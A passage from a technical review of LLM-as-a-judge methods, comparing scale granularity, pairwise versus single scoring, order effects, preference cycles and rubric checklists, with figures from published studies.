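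Comparisons within the right-hand column avoid this problem because every row uses ten draws at the same temperature. The scale made little difference there, with results ranging from 0.373 to 0.397 and the 1-5 scale highest. This suggests that GPT-4 didn't judge the summaries any worse when it used five levels. Its single scores on that scale probably correlated less well with the experts' scores because so many summaries tied, and averaging broke those ties.

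Stureborg and colleagues report "Kendall's τ" without naming the variant. It is most likely tau-b, the default in SciPy, a widely used Python library. The advantage of 1-10 over 1-5 doesn't depend on which variant they used, assuming the longer scale produced fewer ties. Breaking ties at random leaves tau-a unchanged on average, so tau-a rises only if the judge orders the newly separated pairs better than chance. Tau-b is harder to raise by separating tied pairs because it is more lenient toward ties.

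The fall from 1-10 to 1-100 is less certain. Suppose the figures are tau-b, and the judge tied 40% of pairs on the 1-10 scale and 25% on the 1-100 scale. Leaving aside the experts' ties, which affect both scales equally, the corresponding values of tau-a would be

$$0.428 \times \sqrt{0.60} \approx 0.383 \times \sqrt{0.75} \approx 0.33$$

In that case, a developer who broke ties at random would get equally good orderings from both scales. The real tie rates would show whether this is true, but Stureborg and colleagues don't report them.

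If they computed tau-b separately for each article, the average may also have left out articles on which every output got the same score. When Deutsch and colleagues rounded a translation metric's decimal scores into a few equal-width buckets, its average tau-b rose by a large margin, partly because sentences whose translations all landed in the same bucket dropped out of the average. This effect favors coarse scales, so it can't explain why 1-10 beat 1-5.

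### Relevance labels for search results

Research on search engines provides a larger test. A search engine typically retrieves perhaps 100 documents by matching keywords, then a language model scores each one's relevance to the query and ranks the documents by score. This is single-score judgment, though relevance is a narrower quality than the overall merit of a chatbot's answer. Public datasets contain human relevance labels for many documents, so researchers can compare the model's ranking with those labels.

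The usual measure is NDCG@10, which stands for normalized discounted cumulative gain over the top ten results. If $g_i$ is the human relevance label of the document in position $i$, then

$$\text{DCG@10} = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

and NDCG@10 divides this sum by the largest value that any order of the documents could achieve. A perfect order gets 1. Suppose people give one document a 2 and another a 1, and the judge ties them. If the weaker document lands first, the sum is 1 + 2/1.585, or 2.26, compared with 2.63 for the right order, so NDCG is 0.86. Errors near the top cost the most, and the order of documents below the tenth place doesn't count.

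In *Likert or Not*, Godfrey, Nie and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o score the top 100 keyword matches for each query in ten public datasets, using scales with 2 to 11 levels. The datasets include TREC-DL 2019, which covers web search, and Touché, which contains arguments on debated questions.

| Levels | TREC-DL 2019 | Touché | Average of ten datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.645 | 0.427 | 0.527 |
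| 3 | 0.711 | 0.417 | 0.558 |
| 5 | 0.736 | 0.400 | 0.568 |
| 7 | 0.747 | 0.387 | 0.574 |
| 11 | 0.737 | 0.359 | 0.571 |

More levels helped on every dataset except Touché, but with quickly diminishing returns. Adding a third level produced about two thirds of the average improvement from 2 levels to 7. With two levels, the judge may label dozens of the 100 documents relevant, so the top ten depend on how the software breaks ties. The small average decline from 7 levels to 11 came almost entirely from Touché. On the other nine datasets, the two scales differed by about 0.001.

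On Touché, every increase in levels made the ranking worse. Godfrey and colleagues suspect a mismatch between their general prompt about relevance and the dataset's more specific task of finding arguments. A finer scale lets a judge follow its criterion more closely, which makes the ranking worse if the criterion is wrong. *Generating Diverse Criteria On-the-Fly to Improve Pointwise LLM Rankers* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a result that fits this explanation. Giving GPT-4 written criteria for each query, while keeping the 0-10 scale, raised NDCG@10 on Touché from 0.252 to 0.305 but hardly changed it on a dataset of COVID-19 research.

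Another weakness of the design is that Godfrey and colleagues described every level in the prompt, so the 11-level prompt also contained much more detailed instructions. It specified, for instance, that a document containing only a keyword from the query deserves a 1. Some of the gain may come from these descriptions. Guo and colleagues compared 0-10 with 0-20 without describing the levels and found no benefit from the longer scale, with averages of 0.478 and 0.475 over eight datasets.

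### Why the third label helps

Zhuang, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Yes and No*, had already separated the effect of ties from the effect of the labels themselves, using Google's FLAN PaLM2 S on eight of the same datasets. With only "Relevant" and "Not Relevant" as labels, average NDCG@10 was 0.479. Adding "Somewhat Relevant" and changing the top label to "Highly Relevant" raised it to 0.499. A fourth label, "Perfectly Relevant", gave 0.497, and a 0-4 scale gave 0.502. These figures use the probability-weighted average of the labels, which rarely produces ties even with two labels, so the third label must have helped in some way other than by breaking ties.

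Zhuang and colleagues also ranked documents by the label the model actually output, ignoring the probabilities:

| Scale | Output label only | Probability-weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| 3 labels | 0.399 | 0.499 |
| 4 labels | 0.426 | 0.497 |
| 0-4 | 0.445 | 0.502 |

Each additional level helped when they used only the output label, but going beyond three labels made almost no difference when they used the probabilities. The fourth and fifth levels therefore seem to help mainly by breaking ties, which a developer who can read the probabilities can do with only three levels.

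Zhuang and colleagues varied the weight of the third label, "Somewhat Relevant", in the average. When it counted as much as "Highly Relevant", NDCG@10 fell to 0.478, the level of the two-label prompt. When its weight was zero, NDCG@10 was 0.500. The ranking then depended only on the probability of "Highly Relevant", so a single, stricter dividing line was enough to beat the two-label prompt. With a middle label for partly relevant documents, the model reserved the top label for the best ones. This matters a lot for NDCG@10, which covers only the top ten results, and might matter less for a measure that covers all the documents.

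Adding written definitions of the labels to the two-label prompt raised its score from 0.479 to 0.491, more than half of the way to the three-label result without definitions. With definitions, the three-label prompt reached 0.503. The form of the labels also mattered, since a 0-2 scale has three levels too but scored only 0.477. Moving from two labels to three improved the score by 0.026 for FLAN UL2, an open model, but by less than 0.005 for a smaller version of PaLM2.

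On longer numeric scales, performance stayed nearly flat from 0-4 to 0-8, slipped to 0.494 on 0-9 and dropped to 0.475 on 0-10, below the result for the two-label prompt. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that models struggle with overly fine scales. The drop on 0-10 could also be a side effect of how they computed the scores, because 10 is the first score with two digits. If the model writes it as "1" followed by "0", then "1" is always at least as probable as "10", so a document that deserves a 10 gets at least as much credit for a 1. Godfrey and colleagues used only GPT-4o's output score and saw no such drop on 0-10.

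Guo and colleagues varied the scoring scale in their own system, in which GPT-4 plays several annotators who each write criteria and score the document. On the two datasets they tested, Touché and the COVID-19 collection, results improved as the annotators' scale grew from 0-3 to 0-10, then stayed level up to 0-20. However, the system adds up the annotators' scores, so with three annotators even the 0-3 scale allows ten different totals.

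### Finer scores against ranked lists

Several earlier studies found that language models rank documents better when they see several at once and put them in order (listwise ranking) than when they score each one separately. This encouraged the view that models are better at relative judgments than at absolute ones. But Godfrey and colleagues point out that the single-score judges in those studies usually had only two labels.

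A repeat of the comparison gave the absolute judges 11 levels instead of yes/no labels, using GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B. The listwise judges saw 20 documents at a time and used about 3.4 times as many tokens. Listwise ranking was significantly better in only 9 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset, all of them on DBPedia, SciFact and News. Yes/no labels therefore accounted for part of the apparent weakness of absolute judgment.

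Differences that aren't statistically significant can still be real. GPT-4o averaged 0.571 over the ten datasets with 11 levels and 0.585 with one of the listwise methods. The models may also have seen the public datasets during training, which could make the two approaches look more alike than they are, so Godfrey and colleagues built two private datasets from tax and accounting searches, with relevance labels from subject experts. Listwise ranking was significantly better in all but one of the tests on these datasets. On full documents, one listwise method raised GPT-4o's score from 0.619 to 0.645 and Llama's from 0.564 to 0.626.

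Single scores did better, however, at separating relevant documents from irrelevant ones across all queries. Godfrey and colleagues tested this by also having the listwise judges score each document from 0 to 10. On each of two standard measures, the listwise scores were significantly worse than the single scores in at least 15 of the 40 combinations and better in 10. A developer who needs a fixed cutoff may therefore prefer single scores, even where a ranked list gives a better order.

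### Scores that conflict with comparisons

If a judge gives two answers a 4 each but picks a winner when it sees them side by side, it may have detected a difference that its scores couldn't express. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) use such cases to argue that five-point scales lose information. They use 10,800 pairs of answers to questions from MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests. For each pair, the judge scores both answers separately and also compares them directly.

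Let $S_x$ and $S_y$ be the two scores, and let $C$ be 1 if the judge prefers answer $x$ in the comparison, -1 if it prefers $y$, and 0 for a tie. The conflict ratio is the share of pairs on which the scores and the comparison give different results:

$$\text{CR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[\operatorname{sign}(S_x - S_y) \neq C\right]$$

Wang, Song and colleagues found that the conflict ratio fell consistently as the scale grew from 5 levels to 10 and then to 100. They recommend longer scales partly for this reason.

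But the conflict ratio counts every tied score as a conflict if the comparison names a winner, so a scale can lower the ratio just by producing fewer ties. Suppose a judge ties the scores of 30 pairs out of 100, and the comparison names a winner in 26 of them. The other 70 pairs include 5 conflicts, so the ratio is 31%. If coin flips break all 30 ties, about 13 of the 26 pairs will match the comparison and 13 will still conflict. The four pairs that tied in both the scores and the comparison also become conflicts. That makes 13 + 4 + 5 = 22 conflicts, so the ratio falls to 22%, although the coin flips contain no information about the answers. Random tie-breaking lowers the ratio whenever the comparison names a winner in more than two thirds of the pairs with tied scores.

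A fairer test of extra levels would first remove most of the ties by other means. An experiment in the same paper comes close to this. Wang, Song and colleagues first replaced the single score on the 5-point scale with a weighted average, using softmax-normalized probabilities, which makes ties much rarer. They then switched to a 100-point scale. The conflict ratios, in percent, were:

| Judge | 5 points, single score | 5 points, weighted average | 100 points, weighted average |
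|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.73 | 26.10 | 24.54 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.32 | 17.08 | 17.94 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 24.35 | 24.03 | 22.10 |
| GPT-4o | 27.95 | 25.50 | 24.01 |

The 100-point scale lowered the ratio by 1.5 to 2 points for three judges and raised it by 0.86 points for Llama 3.1 70B. With 10,800 pairs, a rise of that size could be sampling error. For that judge, all of the improvement came from the weighted average. The modest gains for the other three are better evidence for fine scales than the overall trend from 5 to 100 points, although some ties remain after the weighted average, and the longer scale can break them.

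Even a real reduction in conflicts doesn't mean that a judge agrees better with people, because the conflict ratio only measures how often the judge's scores contradict its own comparisons. A judge that always prefers the longer answer, both in its scores and in its comparisons, would have a conflict ratio close to zero. Wang, Song and colleagues say they aim to make evaluations consistent, not to improve agreement between judges and humans. They check their scores against reference scores that people had reviewed, but they compare methods only on the same scale, 5-point with 5-point and 100-point with 100-point. That check supports the weighted average but doesn't show which scale is closer to human judgment.

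They also trained two small models on pairs of better and worse answers, which a judge had selected using either plain 5-point scores or weighted averages on a 100-point scale. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with a reference model's, the second method raised the win rate from 20.9% to 24.2% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 15.1% to 18.8% for Qwen2.5 7B. After a correction for answer length, the gains shrank to 1.4 and 1.7 points. The two methods differ in both the scale and the averaging, so the experiment can't show how much the extra levels contributed. GPT-4o, not people, decided which answers won.

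## The case for comparing two answers instead of scoring one

A judge that scores a single answer applies a standard that the prompt describes only loosely. If it applies that standard more strictly to one answer than to the next, two equally good answers get different scores. Advocates of pairwise comparison argue that this inconsistency causes much of the noise in judge scores, and that changing the number of levels on the scale can't fix it. In a comparison, the judge measures the two answers against each other, so it doesn't need a consistent standard for a 7.

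*AffectOmni* (2026) trains a model to reason about emotions in social scenes and art. According to the paper, absolute scores drift and cluster, so outputs of different quality get similar scores. Its judge therefore compares all the candidate answers to a question before scoring each from 1 to 10.

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites a study of essays in which both people and language models were more reliable at relative judgments than at scoring against a fixed standard. Part of such a gap can come from how reliability is calculated, because only the coefficient for absolute scores counts differences in leniency as error. A better test is to have judges both compare answers and score them individually.

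### How reliable one judge can be

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, ran such a test as part of a study of about 350,000 judgments. In the main experiment, nine judges scored answers from 0 to 5, three times each. The answers came from 42 systems (14 models with three prompt configurations each). Anand wanted to know how well one judge's average scores separate the systems, and whether asking more questions would help.

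A system's average score from one judge combines several things. One is the system's quality, as judges in general would see it. Another is the judge's leniency, which shifts all systems equally and so doesn't affect their order. There is also error from the particular questions, which shrinks as the number of questions grows. What remains is the judge's own taste for that system: one judge may consistently favor a chatty model that other judges find average. More questions don't reduce this part, because the judge shows the same taste on every question. With unlimited questions, the reliability of a single judge therefore approaches a ceiling:

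$$\text{ceiling} = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_{sj}^2}$$

Here $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance in quality between systems, and $\sigma_{sj}^2$ is the variance from individual judges' tastes. For MT-Bench, Anand estimates $\sigma_s^2$ at 0.044 and the ceiling at 0.600, which implies a $\sigma_{sj}^2$ of about 0.029. Averaging several judges' scores helps because it divides $\sigma_{sj}^2$ by the number of judges.

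The nine judges included a deliberately weak model and an outdated one. Anand treats the six current models as the main result, and their ceilings are much higher:

| Questions | Ceiling, all nine judges | Ceiling, six current judges |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 |
| Anand's own set | 0.746 | 0.929 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 |

In the pairwise test, four judges compared 12 systems with a fixed baseline, GPT-4o mini, on 24 questions, judging every pair twice in each order. After Anand dropped incomplete data, 11 systems and 19 questions remained. The ceiling was 0.986, with a 95% interval from 0.934 to 1. Without the oldest models, it was 0.954 or 0.974, depending on the order of the answers, and the lowest bound was 0.824.

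Anand argues that even these lower bounds, 0.934 and 0.824, exceed every ceiling for single scores, which it puts at 0.600 to 0.798. That range omits three of the four ceilings for current judges. The omitted ceilings run from 0.829 to 0.929, so 0.934 is barely above the highest and 0.824 is below all three. The central estimates still favor comparisons, but with current judges the advantage is much less certain than the paper suggests.

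A better prompt for single scores also closed part of the gap. When Anand replaced the generic 0-5 prompt with MT-Bench's own, the ceiling on matched data rose from 0.623 to 0.798. The new prompt had a 1-10 scale, different wording, and reference answers for math, reasoning and coding questions, so we can't tell how much the scale contributed. The reference answers fit the argument for comparisons because they give the judge something to compare a single answer with.

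Reliability here means that judges agree with each other about the systems, not necessarily with people. On SummEval, Anand raised reliability from 0.711 to 0.959 by adding judges and articles, but the judges' agreement with the experts' ratings, measured by Kendall's tau, rose only from 0.596 to 0.710 and then stopped improving.

### Order effects

In Anand's comparisons, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when the same answer came second. This advantage varied between systems, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points and a maximum of 25, so using only one order can change the ranking even if every system goes first. Anand found that the typical improvement in win rate in published papers was 7.0 points, smaller than the average order effect. Only about 16% of the papers in Anand's audit controlled for order.

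The standard remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and average the results, which doubles the cost. Anand's ceiling of 0.986 already includes this correction. Even so, one judge could reliably detect only differences in win rate of at least 19.1 points with 30 questions, or 9.8 points with 805. Adding questions beyond that would hardly help, because the variance from the judge's taste, 0.0011, sets a minimum of

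$$1.96\sqrt{2 \times 0.0011} \approx 0.092$$

or 9.2 points. The ceiling is high partly because the systems differed so much, with win rates from 10% to 87%. A judge can separate such systems easily and still be unable to tell two similar ones apart.

### Agreement with human choices

Wang and colleagues tested three formats against human-checked labels from RewardBench and MT-Bench. The judge scored one answer at a time from 1 to 9, scored both answers in the same prompt, or picked the better of the two. Prompts with two answers were run in both orders. The accuracies below, in percent, use the judge's probabilities and not just its output. Each is the better of two results, one with a short written explanation before the verdict and one without.

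| Judge | Benchmark | One answer, scored | Two answers, both scored | Two answers, winner named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | RewardBench | 88.0 | 87.6 | **90.5** |
| GPT-4o | MT-Bench | 83.6 | 86.8 | **87.3** |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RewardBench | **79.3** | 76.8 | 74.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MT-Bench | 81.5 | **82.3** | 80.0 |
| Mistral 7B | RewardBench | **72.1** | 71.0 | 63.9 |
| Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | 74.0 | **80.4** | 73.5 |
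| Prometheus 2 7B | RewardBench | **75.2** | 70.8 | 69.7 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | MT-Bench | **81.6** | 80.9 | 75.4 |

GPT-4o did best when it picked the better of two answers. On RewardBench, most of its gain came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 88.0% to 93.6%. One possible reason is that an error in code is easier to spot next to a correct version.

The three small judges did worse when they named a winner. Llama also reached 74.2% only when it wrote an explanation first, and got 68.6% without one. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two answers takes a more capable judge. On MT-Bench, however, Llama and Mistral did best when they scored both answers side by side, so seeing a second answer can help even a small judge that keeps a nine-point scale.

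Order effects explain much of the small judges' difficulty. In one version of the test, Llama could choose the first answer, the second answer or a tie. Its accuracy on RewardBench was 56.7% when Wang and colleagues combined its verdicts from the two orders, and 73.1% when they added up the probabilities from both orders before picking a winner. If the judge favors answer A with 90% probability in one order and answer B with 60% in the other, the two verdicts cancel out, but the combined probabilities favor A by 1.3 to 0.7.

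Comparisons can also be coarse or fine. With two options, the judge names the better answer. A third option allows ties, and five options also separate slightly better from much better. Llama's accuracy on RewardBench was 74.2% with two options, 73.2% with three and 70.0% with five. GPT-4o's accuracy barely changed, at 90.5%, 90.4% and 89.5%. Extra levels can therefore hurt a weak judge even when it has a second answer to compare against. They still added some information for GPT-4o, whose five-option verdicts on MT-Bench came closest to the share of people who preferred each answer, with a mean squared error of 0.087, compared with 0.101 for two options.

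### Ordering and placement

A small judge can do better with comparisons than with single scores. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) cites a study in which Llama 3.1 8B graded essays from TOEFL11, a collection of writing by English learners. The model's weighted kappa with human grades was 0.021 when it scored essays one at a time and 0.633 when it compared them. As with the lenient judge in the first section, the low figure doesn't necessarily mean that the model put the essays in the wrong order.

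In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) aimed to separate how a judge orders papers from where it places them on a scale. They had GPT-4o mini evaluate the abstracts of 232 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The judge first rated each paper from 1 to 10, and it also compared papers in pairs, about ten times per paper. Huang and Zhou converted the comparison results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, and rescaled them to run from 1 to 10.

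The two methods ordered the papers about equally well. The Spearman correlation with the reviewers' average scores was 0.422 for single ratings and 0.410 for comparisons. But 97% of the single ratings fell between 6 and 8. A cutoff at 6 rejected only 4.3% of the papers that reviewers had scored below 6 when applied to the single ratings, but 66.4% when applied to the Elo ratings from the comparisons.

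Huang and Zhou then tested all 11,513 scored submissions, adjusting each method's cutoff to reject the same share of papers as the reviewers' scores did. Cohen's kappa for these accept-or-reject decisions was 0.112 for single ratings and 0.079 for comparisons, and the single ratings took about a quarter as many calls to the model. Both values are low compared with the 0.341 that a single human reviewer reached against the average of the others. The results suggest that the comparisons' apparent advantage came from where the scores fell relative to the cutoff, which a developer can correct with fewer calls by adjusting the cutoff for single ratings. That adjustment doesn't break ties, though, and 87 of the 232 papers shared the highest single rating, so a conference couldn't use those ratings to pick the best 20.

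A prompt can also give the judge a reference point without asking it to compare two answers. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes doing this with a scored answer to another question from the same category. When Huang and Zhou added three similar papers with known scores to their prompt, the correlation fell from 0.422 to 0.369. They attribute the drop mainly to the examples' narrow range of scores.

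In Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin's *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026), some judges agreed more with experts when they scored replies separately than when they compared them. Twelve open models evaluated replies to hateful posts. When judging which of two replies to the same post was more coherent, Qwen 2.5 72B reached a kappa of 0.35 with experts if the researchers derived the winner from its single scores, and 0.25 if it compared the replies directly. Mixtral 8x7B's kappas were 0.34 and 0.07. These are selected cases, and the two formats didn't differ significantly across all the judges. The test may also favor single scores, because the experts scored each reply separately and never compared two. Half of the pairs in the coherence test were ties because both replies had the same expert score.

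### Distracting style

Seeing two answers together can draw a judge's attention to differences that shouldn't matter. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) first recorded which of two MT-Bench answers each judge preferred. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, with instructions not to change the facts or correct any errors. The judges were four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The rewriting flipped about 35% of their preferences in comparisons, but only 9% when they scored each answer separately from 1 to 7. Tripathi and colleagues had already swapped the order of the answers and allowed ties, so those measures don't solve the problem.

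The single scores may have changed less often partly because they were less sensitive to any difference. In a second experiment, the judges rated how well answers followed formatting rules that a program could check. When both answers followed every rule, single scores tied 85% to 93% of the time, and comparisons only 2% to 7%. But insensitivity can't be the whole explanation, because when the worse answer broke one or two of the three rules, making it sound assertive led comparisons to pick the better answer much less often, while single scores remained about as accurate.

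The flips on MT-Bench don't necessarily mean worse agreement with people. Tripathi and colleagues measured changes from the judge's own earlier verdict, and people may also prefer an assertive answer when they see it next to a hesitant one. A judge that shares this bias could predict human votes better while being worse at identifying the correct answer.

RewardBench has human-checked labels, and its Chat Hard category draws partly on LLMBar, a benchmark whose worse answers are often superficially appealing. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the small judges got 54% to 59% of these pairs right when they scored answers one at a time, but only 41% to 45%, worse than chance, when they scored both side by side. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 79.8% to 70.8% with the same change, but it was 79.4% when GPT-4o simply named the winner. A strong judge can therefore avoid most of this drop by naming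 the better answer instead of scoring both.

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) found in *The Comparative Trap* that comparing answers strengthens judges' preference for long answers and an authoritative tone. To counter this, they had the judge reason about each answer separately before comparing the two. This method improved comparisons on LLMBar and still beat single scores on MT-Bench.

The weakness also lets developers game leaderboards. Tripathi and colleagues rewrote the answers of the three lowest-ranked models in a more assertive style, and those models rose sharply in a ranking based on comparisons but much less in one based on single scores.

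### Winners that change between runs

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, repeated each comparison 50 times with two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini. The 29 pairs of answers were deliberately close, with both answers averaging above 9 out of 10. On average, 13.6% of runs disagreed with the most common verdict for that pair. In one case 56% did, which is possible because the judge could also declare a tie. The judges' average scores for the two answers differed by only 0.19 points for GPT-4o mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1 mini. Yagubyan concludes that comparisons can produce a winner even when the scores are almost the same.

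But the single scores also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.60 for the same answer, so the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 0.85. If the true gap between two answers is 0.36 and the errors follow a bell curve, one pair of scores would rank the two answers in the wrong order about a third of the time. With a gap of 0.19, it would do so about 41% of the time. This is a rough estimate, since the gaps varied and the scores were whole numbers, but it suggests that the comparisons were steadier than the scores.

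Allowing ties did not remove the instability. Setting the temperature to 0 lowered the disagreement from about 14% to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. Repeating a comparison at the default temperature also helps. A majority vote over 11 runs matched the 50-run verdict 95% of the time on average, though the closest pairs needed more than 50 runs. An evenly split vote is reasonable when two answers are equally good, and a developer can record it as a tie.

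### Preference cycles

Comparisons can also contradict each other. A judge may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so no ranking fits its verdicts. It may also tie A with B and B with C, yet prefer A to C. Wang, Song and colleagues counted how often a set of five answers contained at least one such contradiction. Their baseline method judged each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if the verdicts differed. Their improved method added up the probabilities from both orders before deciding the verdict.

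| Judge | Sets with a contradiction, baseline | Sets with a contradiction, combined probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.69% | 17.76% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.03% | 8.46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15.22% | 4.40% |
| GPT-4o | 24.33% | 6.01% |

These percentages look high partly because each set of five answers contains ten groups of three, and one contradictory group is enough for the whole set to count. If contradictions occur independently across groups, Llama 3.1 70B's 15.22% of sets corresponds to fewer than 2% of groups, and GPT-4o's 24.33% to about 3%.

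Most of the contradictions involved ties, and those aren't always mistakes. Suppose a judge can detect only differences of at least half a point, and three answers deserve 7.0, 7.4 and 7.8. It will tie the first with the second and the second with the third, but correctly prefer the third to the first. Allowing ties means the judge doesn't have to pick a winner arbitrarily, but it makes these contradictions more likely. Combining the probabilities makes ties rarer, so it was bound to remove some contradictions. It also slightly improved agreement with human-reviewed labels, from 78.7% to 81.5% for GPT-4o.

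Better prompts seem to help less. *ELSPR* (2025) reports that even GPT-4 gives contradictory preferences, and that an earlier attempt to fix this with six prompt templates helped only a little. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found contradictory preferences when comparing chatbots from the AlpacaEval leaderboard. If preferences form cycles, the leaderboard's ranking could change depending on which reference model it uses.

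### The cost of ranking many answers

Scoring $n$ answers takes $n$ calls to the judge. Comparing every pair in both orders takes $n(n-1)$, which is 30 calls for 6 answers and 9,900 for 100. Each comparison prompt is also longer because it contains two answers.

A sorting algorithm needs only about $n \log_2 n$ comparisons, or roughly 1,300 calls for 100 answers if the judge sees each pair in both orders. But if A beats B and B beats C, the algorithm assumes that A beats C without running that comparison, which can be wrong if the judge's preferences are cyclic. Comparing every answer with one fixed baseline takes only $2n$ calls, but the judge never directly compares the two best answers.

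Tournaments are another way to save calls, with mixed results. Huang and Zhou tried an eight-round Swiss tournament, which pairs papers with similar records. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.080 with the reviewers' scores, compared with 0.410 for Elo ratings with about ten comparisons per paper.

A strong judge can also rank a whole list at once. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rank all six MT-Bench answers to a question in a single call. It put 86.8% of pairs in the right order, nearly matching the 87.3% from separate comparisons. However, this format was the most sensitive to the order in which the answers appeared. In the search experiments by Godfrey and colleagues, ranking a list was usually not significantly better than fine single scores on public datasets.

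### Deciding whether an answer is good enough

A comparison can identify the better of two bad answers without revealing that both are bad. Elo ratings have the same limitation. The formula predicts that A will beat B with probability

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are their ratings. Only the difference between the ratings matters, so adding 100 points to every rating changes none of the predictions. Huang and Zhou's conversion to a 1-10 scale doesn't solve this, because it always gives the lowest-rated paper a 1 and the highest-rated paper a 10. A set of excellent papers would get the same range of scores as a set of poor ones.

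The same problem arises when comparing answers to different questions. The best answer to one question may be worse than the third-best answer to another, but separate rankings can't show this. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) keeps the order from the comparisons and uses a shared set of criteria to put the rankings on one scale. Those criteria bring back an absolute standard, which the comparisons were supposed to make unnecessary.

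Some uses need such a standard from the start. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) gives the examples of grading with a rubric and feedback for students. A teacher can't decide whether a proof deserves half marks just by learning that it is better than another student's. A company that wants to block poor answers could turn comparison into a pass/fail test by publishing an answer only if it beats one that people consider barely acceptable. But someone would have to choose a borderline answer for every question, which is impractical when users can ask anything.

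## The case for scoring separate criteria

An overall score combines several judgments about an answer, such as its accuracy, coverage and tone, without showing how much each one counted. If a person and an LLM judge weight them differently, their scores can differ even when they see the same strengths and faults.

Suppose a person and a judge each score two answers from 0 to 10 on accuracy, completeness and tone, and their scores match exactly. For the overall score, the person weights accuracy at 60%, completeness at 30% and tone at 10%, while the judge weights them at 20%, 60% and 20%.

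| Answer | Accuracy | Completeness | Tone | Person's overall score | Judge's overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 8 | 7.4 | 5.8 |
| B | 6 | 9 | 7 | 7.0 | 8.0 |

The person prefers A, but the judge scores B higher. Changing the number of levels can't fix this disagreement, and in a pairwise comparison they would pick different winners. The judge may also change its weights from one answer to the next. If it used the person's weights for A and its own for B, it would give 7.4 and 8.0, and the two scores wouldn't reflect a single standard.

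When a judge scores each criterion separately, a formula combines the scores, so every answer is weighted the same way. If the formula's weights differ from a person's, the totals will still differ from that person's overall scores.

### Graded dimensions and yes/no checks

A rubric is a written set of grading criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes analytic rubrics, which grade several qualities separately (e.g. coherence from 1 to 5), from atomic rubrics, which break quality down into yes/no questions (e.g. whether every word is spelled correctly). Atomic rubrics can be very large; HealthBench, a test of medical answers, has 48,562 yes/no criteria.

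Yes/no checks can produce a fine-grained total from coarse decisions. Ten equally weighted checks have eleven possible totals, as many as a 0-10 scale, but the judge never has to distinguish a 6 from a 7. In practice, answers can end up using far fewer of those totals. If nearly every answer passes the same eight checks, nearly all totals fall between 8 and 10. If all ten checks measure the same thing, answers get either 0 or 10, the same two levels as a single pass/fail verdict.

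Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, work out how much such overlap costs when a checklist has to pick the better of two answers. Each check has an edge $\mu$, the average strength with which it favors the better answer, and a noise variance $\sigma^2$. They derive an upper limit on the checklist's error rate, which falls as the ratio of squared total edge to total noise variance rises. If all $m$ checks count equally, with the same edge and noise and a correlation of $\rho$ between the noise in any two, that ratio is

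$$\frac{(m\mu)^2}{m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2} = \frac{\mu^2}{\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Ten checks with independent noise are ten times as good as one by this measure. If the noise in each pair of checks has a correlation of 0.3, ten checks are only 2.7 times as good as one, and no number of checks would be more than 3.3 times as good.

Irrelevant checks also do harm, because they add noise without adding edge. Adding ten of them to ten good, independent checks would halve the ratio. A check that favors the worse answer is more damaging. If two of ten independent checks favor the worse answer, the total edge is that of six checks but the noise is that of ten, so the ratio falls from 10 to 3.6.

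### A checklist for each quality

*CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested yes/no checklists with twelve judges, from 7-billion-parameter open models to GPT-4 Turbo. It used SummEval's news summaries and Topical-Chat, a set of chatbot replies that people had rated on naturalness, coherence, engagingness and groundedness (whether the reply uses the facts provided). For each quality, people wrote three to five questions, and GPT-4o added more specific ones and removed duplicates. The final checklists had 20 to 35 questions each, and a summary or reply's score was the share of questions answered "yes".

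The baseline was G-Eval, a widely used prompt that has the judge give each quality one graded score, from 1 to 5 on SummEval. The experiment therefore compares two ways of judging a narrow quality and doesn't test whether scoring qualities separately works better than giving one overall score.

| Measure, average of twelve judges | Graded score | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation with people, SummEval | 0.399 | 0.481 |
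| Spearman correlation with people, Topical-Chat | 0.480 | 0.555 |

The 0.480 figure is the average of the judges' individual results. Lee and colleagues report 0.434 in their summary, apparently because they swapped the Spearman and Pearson values for this baseline.

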